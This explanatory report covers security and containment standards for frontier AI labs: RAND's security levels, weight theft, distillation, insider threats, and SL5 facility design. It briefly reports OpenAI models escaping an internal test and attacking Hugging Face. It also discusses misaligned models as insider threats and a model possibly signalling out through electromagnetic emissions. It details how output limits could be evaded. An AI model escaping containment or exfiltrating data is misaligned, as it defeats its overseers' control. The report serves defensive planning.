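# Security standards for frontier AI labs: what high containment would require, what it would cost, and whether competition undermines the spending

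## What does a frontier lab have to protect, and against whom?

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. It needs security to protect its models, code, ideas and systems from people or states that would steal them or tamper with them. It also needs containment, which means keeping a model's own actions inside the systems where it has permission to act. "High containment", a phrase from laboratories that handle dangerous microbes, can mean either or both in AI. How much a lab should spend on security and containment, and whether competition pushes that spending too low, depends first on what the lab has to lose and who wants to take it.

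Most of the vocabulary for discussing this comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the non-profit research organisation RAND. The report ranks attackers and defences on two matching five-step scales.

### The weights

A language model consists of an architecture, which fixes what arithmetic the computer does and in what order, and billions of numbers called weights, which determine its output. Training adjusts the weights little by little to improve the output. The trained weights form a very large file, which normally sits in a data centre, though Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a talk on protecting such centres, that some copies were still on researchers' own laptops.

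A model's weights are expensive to produce, but a thief can copy them. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated in 2024 that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word), so $1,000 would buy roughly 150 million words. A thief would pay only to run the model, not to train it. The thief would also need computing power and the model's architecture, which RAND thinks an attacker might work out from the structure of the weights.

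A stolen copy also escapes the developer's safeguards. When the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can see requests, block some of them and close the accounts of people who misuse the model. It can't do this on somebody else's hardware. The developer also trains the model to refuse certain requests, but whoever holds the weights can change them, and Thiergart warned that a thief could train the refusals away. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, made the same point about models whose developers publish the weights on purpose. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, he called such safeguards "effectively meaningless" once users hold the weights. Technically, a stolen copy is in the same position.

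The owner also cannot recall a copy, as two early leaks showed. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model that approved researchers could download. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports that a file-sharing link to the model appeared on the forum 4chan on 3 March, about a week after Meta began taking requests. The magazine Vice, quoted in Guzman (2023), *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I*, called it the first time a major technology firm's proprietary model had leaked to the public. In a letter to Meta's chief executive (U.S. Senate, 2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley put the word "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta should have known the model would spread, given how little protection the release had.

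The other case came in January 2024, when an anonymous user posted an unfamiliar and very good model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, soon said that "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked version of an old Mistral model. The files were still up when VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* appeared. None of these accounts describes a break-in. In both cases the company had given the file to outsiders it had chosen, so we can learn a good deal from the leaks about spare copies and trusted people, but almost nothing about how well a lab would resist hackers.

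### The research ideas

Labs also have know-how to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "algorithmic insights" for techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a new architecture, a way of cleaning training data, or a trick for running a finished model faster. Such ideas matter a great deal. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models fell by half about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain in efficiency each year.

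Ideas are much harder to guard than weights, partly because they are smaller. Frontier weights run to terabytes, and copying out one terabyte through a connection capped at one megabit per second takes about three months, which gives defenders time to notice. RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether such caps work in practice. An idea may fit into a few sentences or be readable on a screen across the room. Participants in a workshop run by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said that even the core idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

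Training methods are also harder to protect than weights because the engineers who apply them have to understand them. Most staff can use a model through an interface without seeing its weights, so a lab can keep the weights in a few places and monitor those. Knowledge of a training method is in engineers' heads, as well as in code, documents and messages. The workshop's experts therefore worried most about human sources: bribery, planted job candidates, former employees, and people who talk too much. Thiergart gave the example of a Google engineer who, by her account, left with more than 500 documents on chip design.

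A criminal gang would probably want the weights, which it could use immediately, while a well-funded rival might prefer the training method. A stolen method is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, but it can improve every model they build afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to make it more helpful. Someone who stole that idea early would not have gained a model, but would have had a lasting advantage in building new ones.

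A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to the weights or the staff. In distillation, it sends the model large numbers of questions through the ordinary paid or free service and trains its own model on the answers. In a September 2026 warning, three US agencies named six China-based firms that they said had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (Townsend, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, 2026; eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). Securing the weights does not prevent distillation, because the lab sells access to the answers.

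An attacker might also sabotage a lab by poisoning its training data or quietly damaging a model instead of stealing it. Thiergart uses this threat to answer the common objection that security stops mattering if Chinese labs catch up and publish their own weights anyway. She argues that with less left to steal, each side would have more reason to wreck the other's work, especially once AI systems do much of the research and a delay of weeks could decide who leads. Her argument depends mostly on AI research speeding up that sharply, because otherwise a sabotaged lab can repair the damage and catch up.

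### Keeping attackers out and keeping models in

Besides keeping people out, a lab has to contain its own models. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face.

Security specialists have started to treat such a model as a new kind of insider threat, meaning harm done by or through someone with legitimate access. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) starts from the US government's definition, under which an insider may do the harm "wittingly or unwittingly". Because this definition does not require malice, it can apply to a model whether or not models have intentions.

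Some measures therefore protect against both spies and the model itself. A cap on outgoing data slows the copying of weights, whether a spy or the model is doing it. Tight permissions and good logs also help against both. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI puts the two problems under the heading of insider threats. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists the code's duties in this area as background checks, staff training, checks for tampered training data, and sandboxes (isolated test environments) that make it harder for a model to copy itself out.

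Other measures do only one of the jobs. Background checks on new employees do nothing to contain a model. A model with internet access can attack another company while its weights stay in the lab, so even perfect protection of the weights would not have helped Hugging Face. Limiting what the model can reach with its tools helps against such attacks, but it doesn't stop a technician from copying the weights to a hard drive. A lab can do one job well and the other badly, and a single rating for "security" may hide that. Thiergart also expects less of containment than of locks and guards. She thinks no design would hold a system far more intelligent than people indefinitely, though a good one would give us time to find a better answer.

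### RAND's attackers and levels

RAND built its scales largely from interviews with 32 experts, according to its methods chapter, or 31, according to its conclusion. Fourteen of the 32 worked at frontier AI companies, and four more had done so earlier. The rest came mainly from government and the security industry.

With their help RAND drew up 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories:

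- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing passwords and other credentials
- undermining the access-control system
- bypassing that system altogether
- attacks specific to AI, distillation among them
- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps
- physical access, up to an armed break-in
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

RAND listed an attack vector if it found evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world, if several experts vouched for secret cases, or if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely.

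The experts then scored each attack's feasibility from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for five classes of attacker, assuming the victim was an ordinary technology company with basic defences. RAND calls the classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and matches each with a security level, SL1 to SL5. It generally assigns a defence to the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 on the attack it is meant to stop. Eight of the 38 attacks scored 1 for the three weakest classes and higher for at least one of the two strongest, so a company that worries only about criminals may never have planned for them.

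The sizes below are rough ceilings for a single operation, from RAND's definitions as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint them.

| Attacker class | People, time and budget | Typical attackers | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some expertise, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1: can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Individual hackers; skilled groups on low-priority targets | SL2: can likely thwart most opportunistic efforts by professionals |
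| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with less money and real access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: can likely thwart syndicates or insiders |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, plus state resources | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | SL4: can likely thwart most standard operations by leading state-level attackers |
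| OC5 | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion, plus state resources | The most capable states, on their top priorities | SL5: could plausibly claim to thwart most such operations |

The wording weakens at the top. RAND's first four levels "can likely" stop their attacker, while for SL5 it offers only a plausible claim.

RAND first includes insiders at OC3, alongside crime syndicates, because it judged that defending against either takes a similar investment. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a lab at that level. The Mistral leak, which came through a customer's employee with legitimate access, is close to the kind of event SL2 does not address.

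The budgets probably make states look weaker than they are. A state that has already paid for its tools and its stock of unknown software flaws can use them again at little extra cost. It can also keep trying, whereas RAND's scores describe a single operation. The most capable countries can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If each attempt on a lab had a 10 per cent chance of success, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 65 per cent. Even the strongest states can run only a handful of OC5 operations a year, so whether a lab needs SL5 depends on whether it would be among the few targets that a government wants most.

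RAND's report deals with theft, copying or mimicry of model weights. It sets aside sabotage, misuse of the ordinary service and the protection of research ideas, and does not address how to stop a model from attacking outsiders. RAND offers its security levels as benchmarks for security teams to adapt, not as a formal standard.

The scores are less precise than they look in a table, because each is a rounded "center of mass" of expert opinion and most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. The experts agreed fairly well about OC1 to OC3 but much less about OC4 and OC5, which cost the most to defend against. They disagreed even more about defences. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. More data might not settle this soon, since several of the national-security experts said that the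 vast majority of the top-end state attacks they knew of had never become public.

RAND's framework has nonetheless become the common yardstick. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) takes its terminology from it. The accompanying *Threat model* adds research, software and the integrity of models to what must be protected, and counts misaligned models as a further insider threat. Press reports use RAND's levels to grade individual labs, as in Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

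The scale's attacker categories may already be out of date. RAND defined them in 2024 by headcount and budget, but AI changes what a small team can do. Thiergart noted in May 2025 that someone had used o3, an OpenAI model, to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who also led the RAND study, expects AI models to strengthen attackers with few resources. If so, more people each year will be able to breach a lab that stays at SL2.

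## What do the first four security levels require?

The levels are cumulative, so a lab at SL3 also has everything required at SL1 and SL2. RAND's benchmark for each level lists the minimum measures it estimates a lab would need to stop the matching class of attacker. These demands grow quickly from one level to the next.

| | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights may be | Mostly on cloud servers | On servers only, never on laptops | In a few centrally managed places, on dedicated machines | In physically separate setups with a few controlled connections |
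| Deadline for security updates on staff devices | Two weeks, or a month in hard cases | Seven days | Two days for critical updates | As SL3 |
| Security staff | Possibly one person | Qualified responders on call day and night | 24 people or 5% of all staff, whichever is more | About 100 or more |
| Testing | Yearly internal review | Accredited outside testers | Elite outside team with access to code and employee logins | As SL3, by a team with experience of foreign intelligence services |
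| Independent layers of defence | No set number | No set number | Two | Four |

SL3's 5 per cent rule already requires a company with more than 2,000 employees to have over 100 security staff, so SL4's staffing figure adds no further requirement for a lab of that size.

### SL1 and SL2: good practice without gaps

SL1 should stop amateurs. A lab can reach it mostly by buying ordinary products, such as space in a large cloud provider's guarded data centre, a firewall, antivirus software and a login system that requires a code as well as a password. The lab also encrypts the weights, limits who can open them and logs who does. At this stage RAND advises against home-made security tools, which are more likely to introduce flaws than to fix them.

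SL2 is meant to stop professional hackers looking for an easy target, and most of its measures would be familiar to a bank's IT department. The lab must keep the weights on servers, so a lab with copies on researchers' laptops, as Thiergart described, would not meet SL2. Staff log in with a hardware security key, a small device that resists phishing, and use it again for any sensitive action more than a minute or so after the last login. The system records each of these actions in a log that nobody can edit. The security team sends staff fake phishing emails to see who falls for them.

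The hard part is applying these measures to every machine, because an attacker needs only one that has been neglected. The break-in at the password company LastPass began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer, more than two years after the program's maker had fixed the flaw. SL2 therefore sets deadlines for updates, and devices that miss them lose access.

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. At SL2, a dishonest engineer could probably still take the model, because the whole development team may have access to the weights, and researchers may make extra copies on other servers as long as they protect each copy like the original.

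### SL3: fewer copies and narrower access

At SL3 the lab must defend against that engineer and against organised criminals. RAND tells defenders to assume that the attacker starts with some unexpected advantage, such as a staff login, an unknown software flaw, or more time spent studying the system than its developers had. It quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who said that with a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". A lab can't find every flaw in advance, so it reduces the number of places where a flaw would matter.

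The lab therefore keeps the weights in a few central places, perhaps one each for training, research and the public service. Nobody can make another copy on their own authority. Guards check the premises for intruders about every hour, and the lab searches for planted devices about once a month. Any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material must be as secure as the lab itself. This includes suppliers that have nothing to do with AI. Hackers who stole the financial details of 110 million customers of the US retailer Target got in through its heating and ventilation system.

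**A restricted interface.** At SL3 even authorised staff can't open the file of weights. They have to go through one of three arrangements:

- *Fixed operations.* A user sends text to a program, the program runs it through the model, and only the answer comes back. Trusted researchers get two further operations, one that runs inputs forwards through the model and one that sends training corrections backwards through it. RAND thinks these could support reinforcement learning and other further training.
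- *A metered server.* Researchers run any code they like on a server that holds the weights, but the server lets very little data out.
- *A closed room.* Researchers work freely on computers with no outside connection, and nobody may bring storage devices in or out. They can leave only with what they remember or have on paper. This is the most flexible arrangement, but it costs more and is hard to extend to many people.

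Fixed operations need careful review, because some that look harmless can leak all the weights. If a function returns one weight at a time, an engineer can call it until they have every weight. Letting engineers write their own formula for the model's error is just as dangerous, since they could write one whose result reveals a weight.

For the metered server, RAND suggests personal quotas that can add up to more than its suggested limit on total output. The limit is less than 1 per cent of the weights' size per year, but each researcher may take out one gigabyte a month, and RAND gives up to 50 accounts as an example. One dishonest researcher would get very little, but a hacker who controlled all 50 accounts could take out 600 gigabytes a year, or 60 per cent of a one-terabyte model. The lab therefore needs to enforce the total limit as well as the personal quotas.

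A restricted interface stops an employee, or a hacker who has that employee's password, from simply copying the file. It doesn't stop distillation, and it fails if its own code has a serious flaw. It mainly slows down people who study the inside of models. Popular tools for debugging and interpretability research (working out what a model's internal calculations mean) need full access to the weights, so they fit none of these arrangements except, perhaps, the closed room. Much interpretability work is safety research, so a lab that tightened access without building replacement tools could slow the work that is supposed to make its models safer.

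The experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights could be secure only if the lab cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's benchmark allows 100 people on metered servers, 50 in closed rooms and 20 who can make copies. RAND also argues that better interfaces make the exact number less important, which seems right, since a person who can only send text to a model is much less dangerous than one who can read the weights.

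**Approval by several people.** The system blocks any change to the code that guards the weights until at least two people have approved it, and security staff also review the change. Before the lab copies the full weights, for example to a new data centre, several people must approve that specific transfer, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. They also set the number of copies in advance.

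This stops a lone insider, or a thief with one stolen laptop. It doesn't stop two people working together, and it achieves little if reviewers approve whatever a colleague sends them. It also fails if an administrator can force a change through or edit the files directly. SL4 adds a waiting period of at least 24 hours, so an intruder who controls several employees' devices can't propose and approve a change overnight. The delay mostly affects the engineers who run the systems around the weights, and it will cause the most trouble when they need an urgent repair. Researchers whose experiments don't touch that code would probably notice little.

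The lab runs an **insider-threat programme**. It checks every employee's background and rescreens those with sensitive access every six months. It also trains staff to report odd behaviour. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report which found that in almost 40 per cent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

Background checks won't catch everyone, partly because a spy can recruit people who had clean records when they were hired and have no wish to betray their employer. The recruiter doesn't have to say who they work for. RAND suggests they could tell an employee who thinks AI is moving too fast that the theft would help slow it down.

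The lab needs **two independent layers** of security, meaning it believes each would hold even if every other layer had failed. Testers attack each layer separately, and if they break one, the lab treats the whole system as having failed. The extra layer protects against unknown flaws. If an attacker had a 10 per cent chance of getting through each layer, two layers would reduce the chance of getting through them all to 1 per cent, and four to 0.01 per cent. This holds only if the layers fail independently, which they would not if one administrator controlled them all.

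### SL4: putting the controls into hardware

SL4 is meant to defend against intelligence agencies that may know of many undisclosed software flaws at once. RAND concludes that a lab can no longer rely on software or general-purpose hardware at the most important points. The weights go into a "protected setup", which can be a single server or a whole data centre. The lab's own offices count as outside it. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't meet this requirement, though a more specialised service might.

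Technicians remove cameras, microphones and wireless parts from the machines and may fill the USB ports with glue. No one may bring phones or laptops into the area. All traffic in or out passes through special chips that can handle only simple requests for answers or, if necessary, for training. Monitoring logs travel over a one-way link to a separate network, where an intruder can't rewrite them.

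SL4 requires a **hardware limit on output**, which is a cable or device that cannot carry data faster than a set rate. An intruder who controls the lab's software could remove a software limit. The SL4 limit applies to the combined output of all continuous connections out of the setup, whereas at SL3 only metered servers need a limit. RAND gives 5 per cent of the weights' size per year as an example and calls for more research on the right figure.

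A hypothetical example shows why that figure is hard to choose. Suppose a model's weights occupy two terabytes, and a public service sends out a million tokens a second at four bytes each, or four megabytes a second. A thief might also shrink the weights before copying them. Models still work fairly well at four bits per weight, so if the lab stores 16, the smaller copy would take up half a terabyte.

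| Speed at which data leaves | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Time to copy 0.5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second (no real limit) | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 4 megabytes a second (the service's normal traffic) | 5.8 days | 1.4 days |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 5% of the full weights' size per year | 20 years | 5 years |

The service needs 32 megabits a second, so a limit of 10 would force the lab to turn away more than two-thirds of its traffic, and a thief could still finish the theft in under three weeks. A limit of 5 per cent a year would make theft very slow but leave room for only about 800 tokens a second, less than a thousandth of what customers use. The lab could divide the service among more than 1,200 protected setups, each with its own limit, but that would help only if an attacker who broke into one couldn't break into the others the same way.

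So a busy service also needs monitoring. A thief who used the full four megabytes a second would have to replace every customer's answer with stolen data, and customers would notice at once. If the thief hid the data in 1 per cent of the traffic, copying the full weights would take about 19 months and copying the compressed version nearly five months, which would give the lab that long to spot something odd. SL4 therefore includes a system that must match every communication to one of a small set of known kinds and raise an alert about anything else.

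RAND also recommends that the lab set limits as though the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are. Many large models consist of partly separate sub-networks, and RAND warns that even a quarter of the weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities.

Output limits work best where there is little legitimate traffic, as in a training cluster with no customers. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about them, perhaps partly because some had research systems in mind and others a public service. A network limit doesn't stop someone from carrying out a hard drive, and it does little against distillation. It also slows researchers who need to export large results and engineers who move data between sites.

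**Confidential computing.** Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and on the network. To use the data, though, a computer has to decrypt it, and then anyone with control of the machine may be able to read it from memory. Confidential computing closes this gap with a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware that other programs, including the operating system, can't look into. In RAND's version it works like this:

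1. The hardware creates an encryption key inside the protected environment, and the key never leaves.
2. Outside the environment, the weights exist only in a form that this key can unlock.
3. The environment runs only code that the lab has checked and digitally signed beforehand.
4. That code unlocks the weights, calculates the model's answer and releases only the answer.

A dishonest administrator, or a hacker who has taken over the operating system, would then find only unreadable data. The method doesn't help if the signed code has a flaw that lets weights out. The lab also has to protect the weights before they enter the environment, including during training if that happens elsewhere. The method burdens engineers and researchers who want to try new code on the weights, because someone has to check and sign each version. It also makes debugging harder, because nobody can look at the memory.

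RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the right next step, but in mid-2024 RAND judged it not ready for everyday use. The versions then available for GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, also lacked protection against physical tampering. Chip and server makers are still working on the technology, and the programme of a July 2026 workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included talks on it from Qualcomm and Hewlett Packard Enterprise.

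**Stricter sourcing.** At SL3 a lab buys hardware from suppliers with a good reputation. At SL4 it must have the hardware's built-in code audited, which requires the supplier's cooperation. In 2024 RAND found an especially large gap for GPUs and network cards, the parts most essential to an AI data centre. Popular machine-learning platforms also depend on so much outside code that they would probably fail a strict review, and the lab would have to secure them at great effort or write its own.

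SL4 also lets the security team veto decisions about products and working conditions, even commercially important ones, and requires the lab to vet its investors in case one of them puts pressure on security. At SL4 and above, the experts argued most about measures that would damage productivity, collaboration and culture. They agreed more about which measures belonged on each level's list than about which mattered most, so a lab with a limited budget gets little help in deciding where to start. RAND generally advises finishing one level before paying for the next, but it says a lab in a hurry should start early on whatever takes longest.

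### Separate levels for research ideas

Much of this depends on the weights being one large file that a lab can lock away. A lab can't lock away research ideas in the same way, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew up a separate scale of insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which uses the same five classes of attacker. The measures for ideas add to those for weights, but a lab can aim for different levels, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its ideas.

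Their main tool is compartmentalisation, dividing up knowledge so that few people, or none, have all of it. At ISL2 this is informal, and teams share sensitive work only with those who need it. ISL3 requires formal compartments with code names, membership lists and separate confidentiality agreements. At ISL4 the lab encrypts each compartment separately, and the operating system stops even privileged users in one compartment from reading another compartment's files. At ISL5 nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

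These levels intrude much more on daily life than the ones for weights. ISL3 already bans personal devices for AI research and requires clear desks in sensitive areas. Staff at ISL4 work in shielded rooms without wireless internet, follow strict rules on foreign travel and report certain relationships. They must also take holidays, partly because irregularities may surface while they are away. The lab may plant false information to trace leaks. ISL5 bans remote work on the protected ideas and includes on-site living quarters.

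Compartments are especially awkward in AI research because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Participants in the workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mostly agreed that strong protection was needed and would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the benefit justified the expense for a particular organisation. Some experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted the value of physical measures such as soundproofing, while most of those from intelligence work thought them essential for protecting against states.

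A lab can do a lot before it faces that choice. The experts judged several ways of stealing ideas feasible even for amateurs, including through exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. ISL1 and ISL2 deal with many of these with little disruption to daily work. Labs also have to restrict what their AI tools can read as carefully as they restrict what people can read, because a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase might show an engineer material from a compartment they don't belong to.

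### From benchmark to standard

Because the 2024 benchmarks are not a formal standard, two labs could each claim SL3 with rather different protections, and an outside auditor would have no agreed test for either claim. RAND has since worked on a standard for SL3. The programme of the July 2026 workshop lists a talk by Jair Aguirre of RAND, "RAND SL3 Standard", but gives only the title. Thiergart and colleagues had published a first standard for SL5 in May, and Thiergart spoke about SL5 in the same session as Aguirre. No talk on the programme had SL4 in its title.

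NIST held the workshop, *Securing AI Data Center*, as part of its effort to develop standards for secure AI data centres, which the US government's AI Action Plan had called for. The same month, NIST published a draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), *AI Data Center Security Analysis*. The draft analyses threats and security gaps in purpose-built AI data centres and makes basic recommendations, according to a summary by the law firm Wiley, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

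Anyone who turns SL3 into a standard will have to settle points that the 2024 benchmark leaves to each security team. For example, an auditor would need to know what evidence shows that two layers of defence are independent, and how small a stolen copy to assume when checking an output limit.

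## What would a facility built to resist the strongest states look like?

A lab at SL5 tries to withstand a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. When RAND published its security levels in 2024, it acknowledged that some of the measures against such an attacker weren't feasible yet. The SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues is meant to close that gap. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that began in March 2025 and has about 100 people from frontier labs, government and data-centre companies on its technical track. Senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, but they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

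The current draft, version 0.1, has 43 controls, or specific requirements, in ten families. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) has 262, although it covers a level two steps lower. RAND designed its SL3 controls so that a lab could introduce them within six to 12 months. Thiergart and colleagues began instead with what takes years to arrange, mainly buildings, chips and vetted staff. An SL5 lab would also need most of the controls in existing high-security standards, which the task force plans to map in later versions.

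The design is meant mainly for a lab close to fully automating its own research. It includes no public service, on the expectation that such a lab would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. A lab that still wanted to sell its best model would have to put a copy somewhere less secure.

### The building

The design starts from ICD 705, the rules US intelligence agencies follow when building rooms for classified material. Thiergart and colleagues divide a site into Red Zones, where people and machines may handle protected information, and Black Zones, which have no network path to it.

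The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form an unbroken enclosure that muffles speech. It has no windows unless safety codes require them, and ducts, cables and sprinkler pipes must not leave gaps. Fences and controlled areas around it help guards notice intruders before they reach the wall. Staff enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors that stops anyone from slipping in behind a colleague. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if staff leave sensitive material out in the open, or within 15 if they lock it in approved containers. Nobody may bring in a wireless device, a camera or a microphone, which rules out video calls.

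These rules were written for rooms, and an AI site is far bigger. Researchers from the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory estimate that Project Rainier, an Indiana site that Amazon and Anthropic use, has the equivalent of 471,000 high-end processors and 751 megawatts of power (Help Net Security, *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, 2026). A standard cabinet holds 32 processors, so the site would fill about 14,700 cabinets. Racks that draw more than 100 kilowatts also need liquid cooling, and every cooling pipe that enters a Red Zone is another opening to protect.

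These measures would not stop a drone attack. On 1 March 2026 Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain. Thiergart and colleagues include keeping systems available among their aims, but none of the 43 controls covers attack from the air.

### Shielding against electromagnetic leaks

Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals, and its power use rises and falls with the calculations it performs. A spy with a good receiver or a sensor on the power line may be able to work out secrets from these traces. The US government calls protection against such leaks TEMPEST. At an SL5 site, shielding around each Red Zone blocks radio signals, and equipment smooths the power supply. Machines that process the protected models also go into shielded cabinets, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth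 of their original power, at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz.

The shielding probably matters more for encryption keys than for the weights. If a leak carried 1,000 bits a second, a spy could record a 256-bit key in about a quarter of a second, but a terabyte of weights would take some 250 years. The key would be valuable to a spy who already had an encrypted copy of the weights.

Another reason Thiergart and colleagues give for the cabinets is that an advanced model might send messages outside by varying its machine's emissions, though they raise this only as a possibility. They haven't decided whether the cabinets need the full 100 decibels, or whether the machines that hold the weights need separate racks, rooms or buildings.

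There is little public evidence on how badly AI chips leak information. In *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report for the policy think tank IAPS that draws on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich say that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against this kind of spying. They think outside researchers find this hard to check because chip makers keep their designs secret.

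### The network

All protected work takes place on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to outside networks. Staff could still work in San Francisco, for example, if their office was a Red Zone. Links between sites pass through at least two encryption devices from different makers, so a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

Within this network are "weight enclaves", which contain the machines that use the weights directly. An enclave has as little software as possible because attackers can exploit flaws in it. RAND estimated that an amateur has less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable states have more than an 80 per cent chance. Only code that the lab has tested and digitally signed may run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively.

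Researchers have more freedom outside the enclaves, though they are still behind the air gap. People and AI models can try out unreviewed code there on confined machines with few privileges. The protected model could propose an experiment from inside its enclave, and a less capable model outside could run it.

As at SL4, hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so an attempt to steal the weights should fail even if nobody notices it. The lab can stay under the limit by moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, by sending out summaries, or by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. The limit works only if the weights are much larger than all the data that legitimately has to leave. Thiergart and colleagues don't yet give a figure for the limit.

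The air gap doesn't stop attacks that arrive in files. A lab needs large amounts of outside data, especially for training. Help Net Security cites research showing that an attacker needs a nearly constant number of poisoned samples to corrupt a language model, however large the training set is. An SL5 lab would hold incoming data in a physically separate area, where software screens it and people review what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening isn't enough against sophisticated attackers. A patient state could therefore probably get harmful files into the lab, even if it couldn't steal the weights.

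### The chips

An SL5 site also needs confidential computing, as an SL4 site does, but current AI accelerators (the processors that train and run models) don't provide a strong enough version of it. In Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, the isolation of the accelerator's memory depends on a protected area in the server's ordinary processor. Chip makers also don't design against physical attacks.

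Thiergart and colleagues want an accelerator that doesn't have to trust the computer around it, known as the host. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The chip proves its identity with a key that the factory built in, and proves that it started up with approved firmware (the built-in code that controls the hardware).
2. Data arrives encrypted. The chip locks the host out of its memory before decrypting anything.
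3. The chip runs only signed code and encrypts whatever it sends to other accelerators.
4. It encrypts the result before giving the host access again.

The chip must also resist or detect tampering, and might erase its data if someone tries to open it.

Signed code can still leak data if an attacker who controls the host runs approved operations in an unexpected order. Thiergart and colleagues see two possible remedies. One comes from Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which firmware checks that operations follow an approved sequence. The other is to merge operations into larger blocks and check each block, alone and in combination, for leaks. Merging wouldn't need the chip maker's help, but the software might be harder to write. It is unclear whether these methods can handle all of a lab's work, including training and interpretability research.

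Suitable accelerators may also not exist in time. Labs can't add these features to a finished chip, so they have to agree on them with the maker before the design goes to the factory. Labs may not have much influence. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation's gap analysis of existing standards, points out that so few companies sell the key AI hardware that buyers have little bargaining power.

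### The supply chain

The lab must keep an inventory of its direct suppliers and write its security requirements into contracts throughout the supply chain, with checks on fourth- and fifth-tier suppliers. It tests a sample of accelerators before accepting them, and inspects critical parts with X-rays and electrical tests before first use and periodically afterwards. Where it can, it buys from more than one supplier.

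*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Edouard and Jeremie Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI, notes that the United States relies on Chinese manufacturers for key data-centre components. According to TIME's *Exclusive Report*, many of these parts have waiting lists of several years, and the Harrises believe that China might delay replacements after an attack. They describe an attack costing as little as $20,000 that could shut down a $2 billion site for six months to a year. The public version of their report leaves out the details, so outsiders can't check that figure.

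### Staff and continuous monitoring

Thiergart and colleagues assign every job to one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary office access up to custodians of the weights. All staff fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. For the top two levels, the lab also interviews the candidates and their references. Obligations increase with access:

- From the third level, staff report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs.
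- From the fourth, they give notice of travel.
- At the fifth, they accept restrictions on what they do after leaving.

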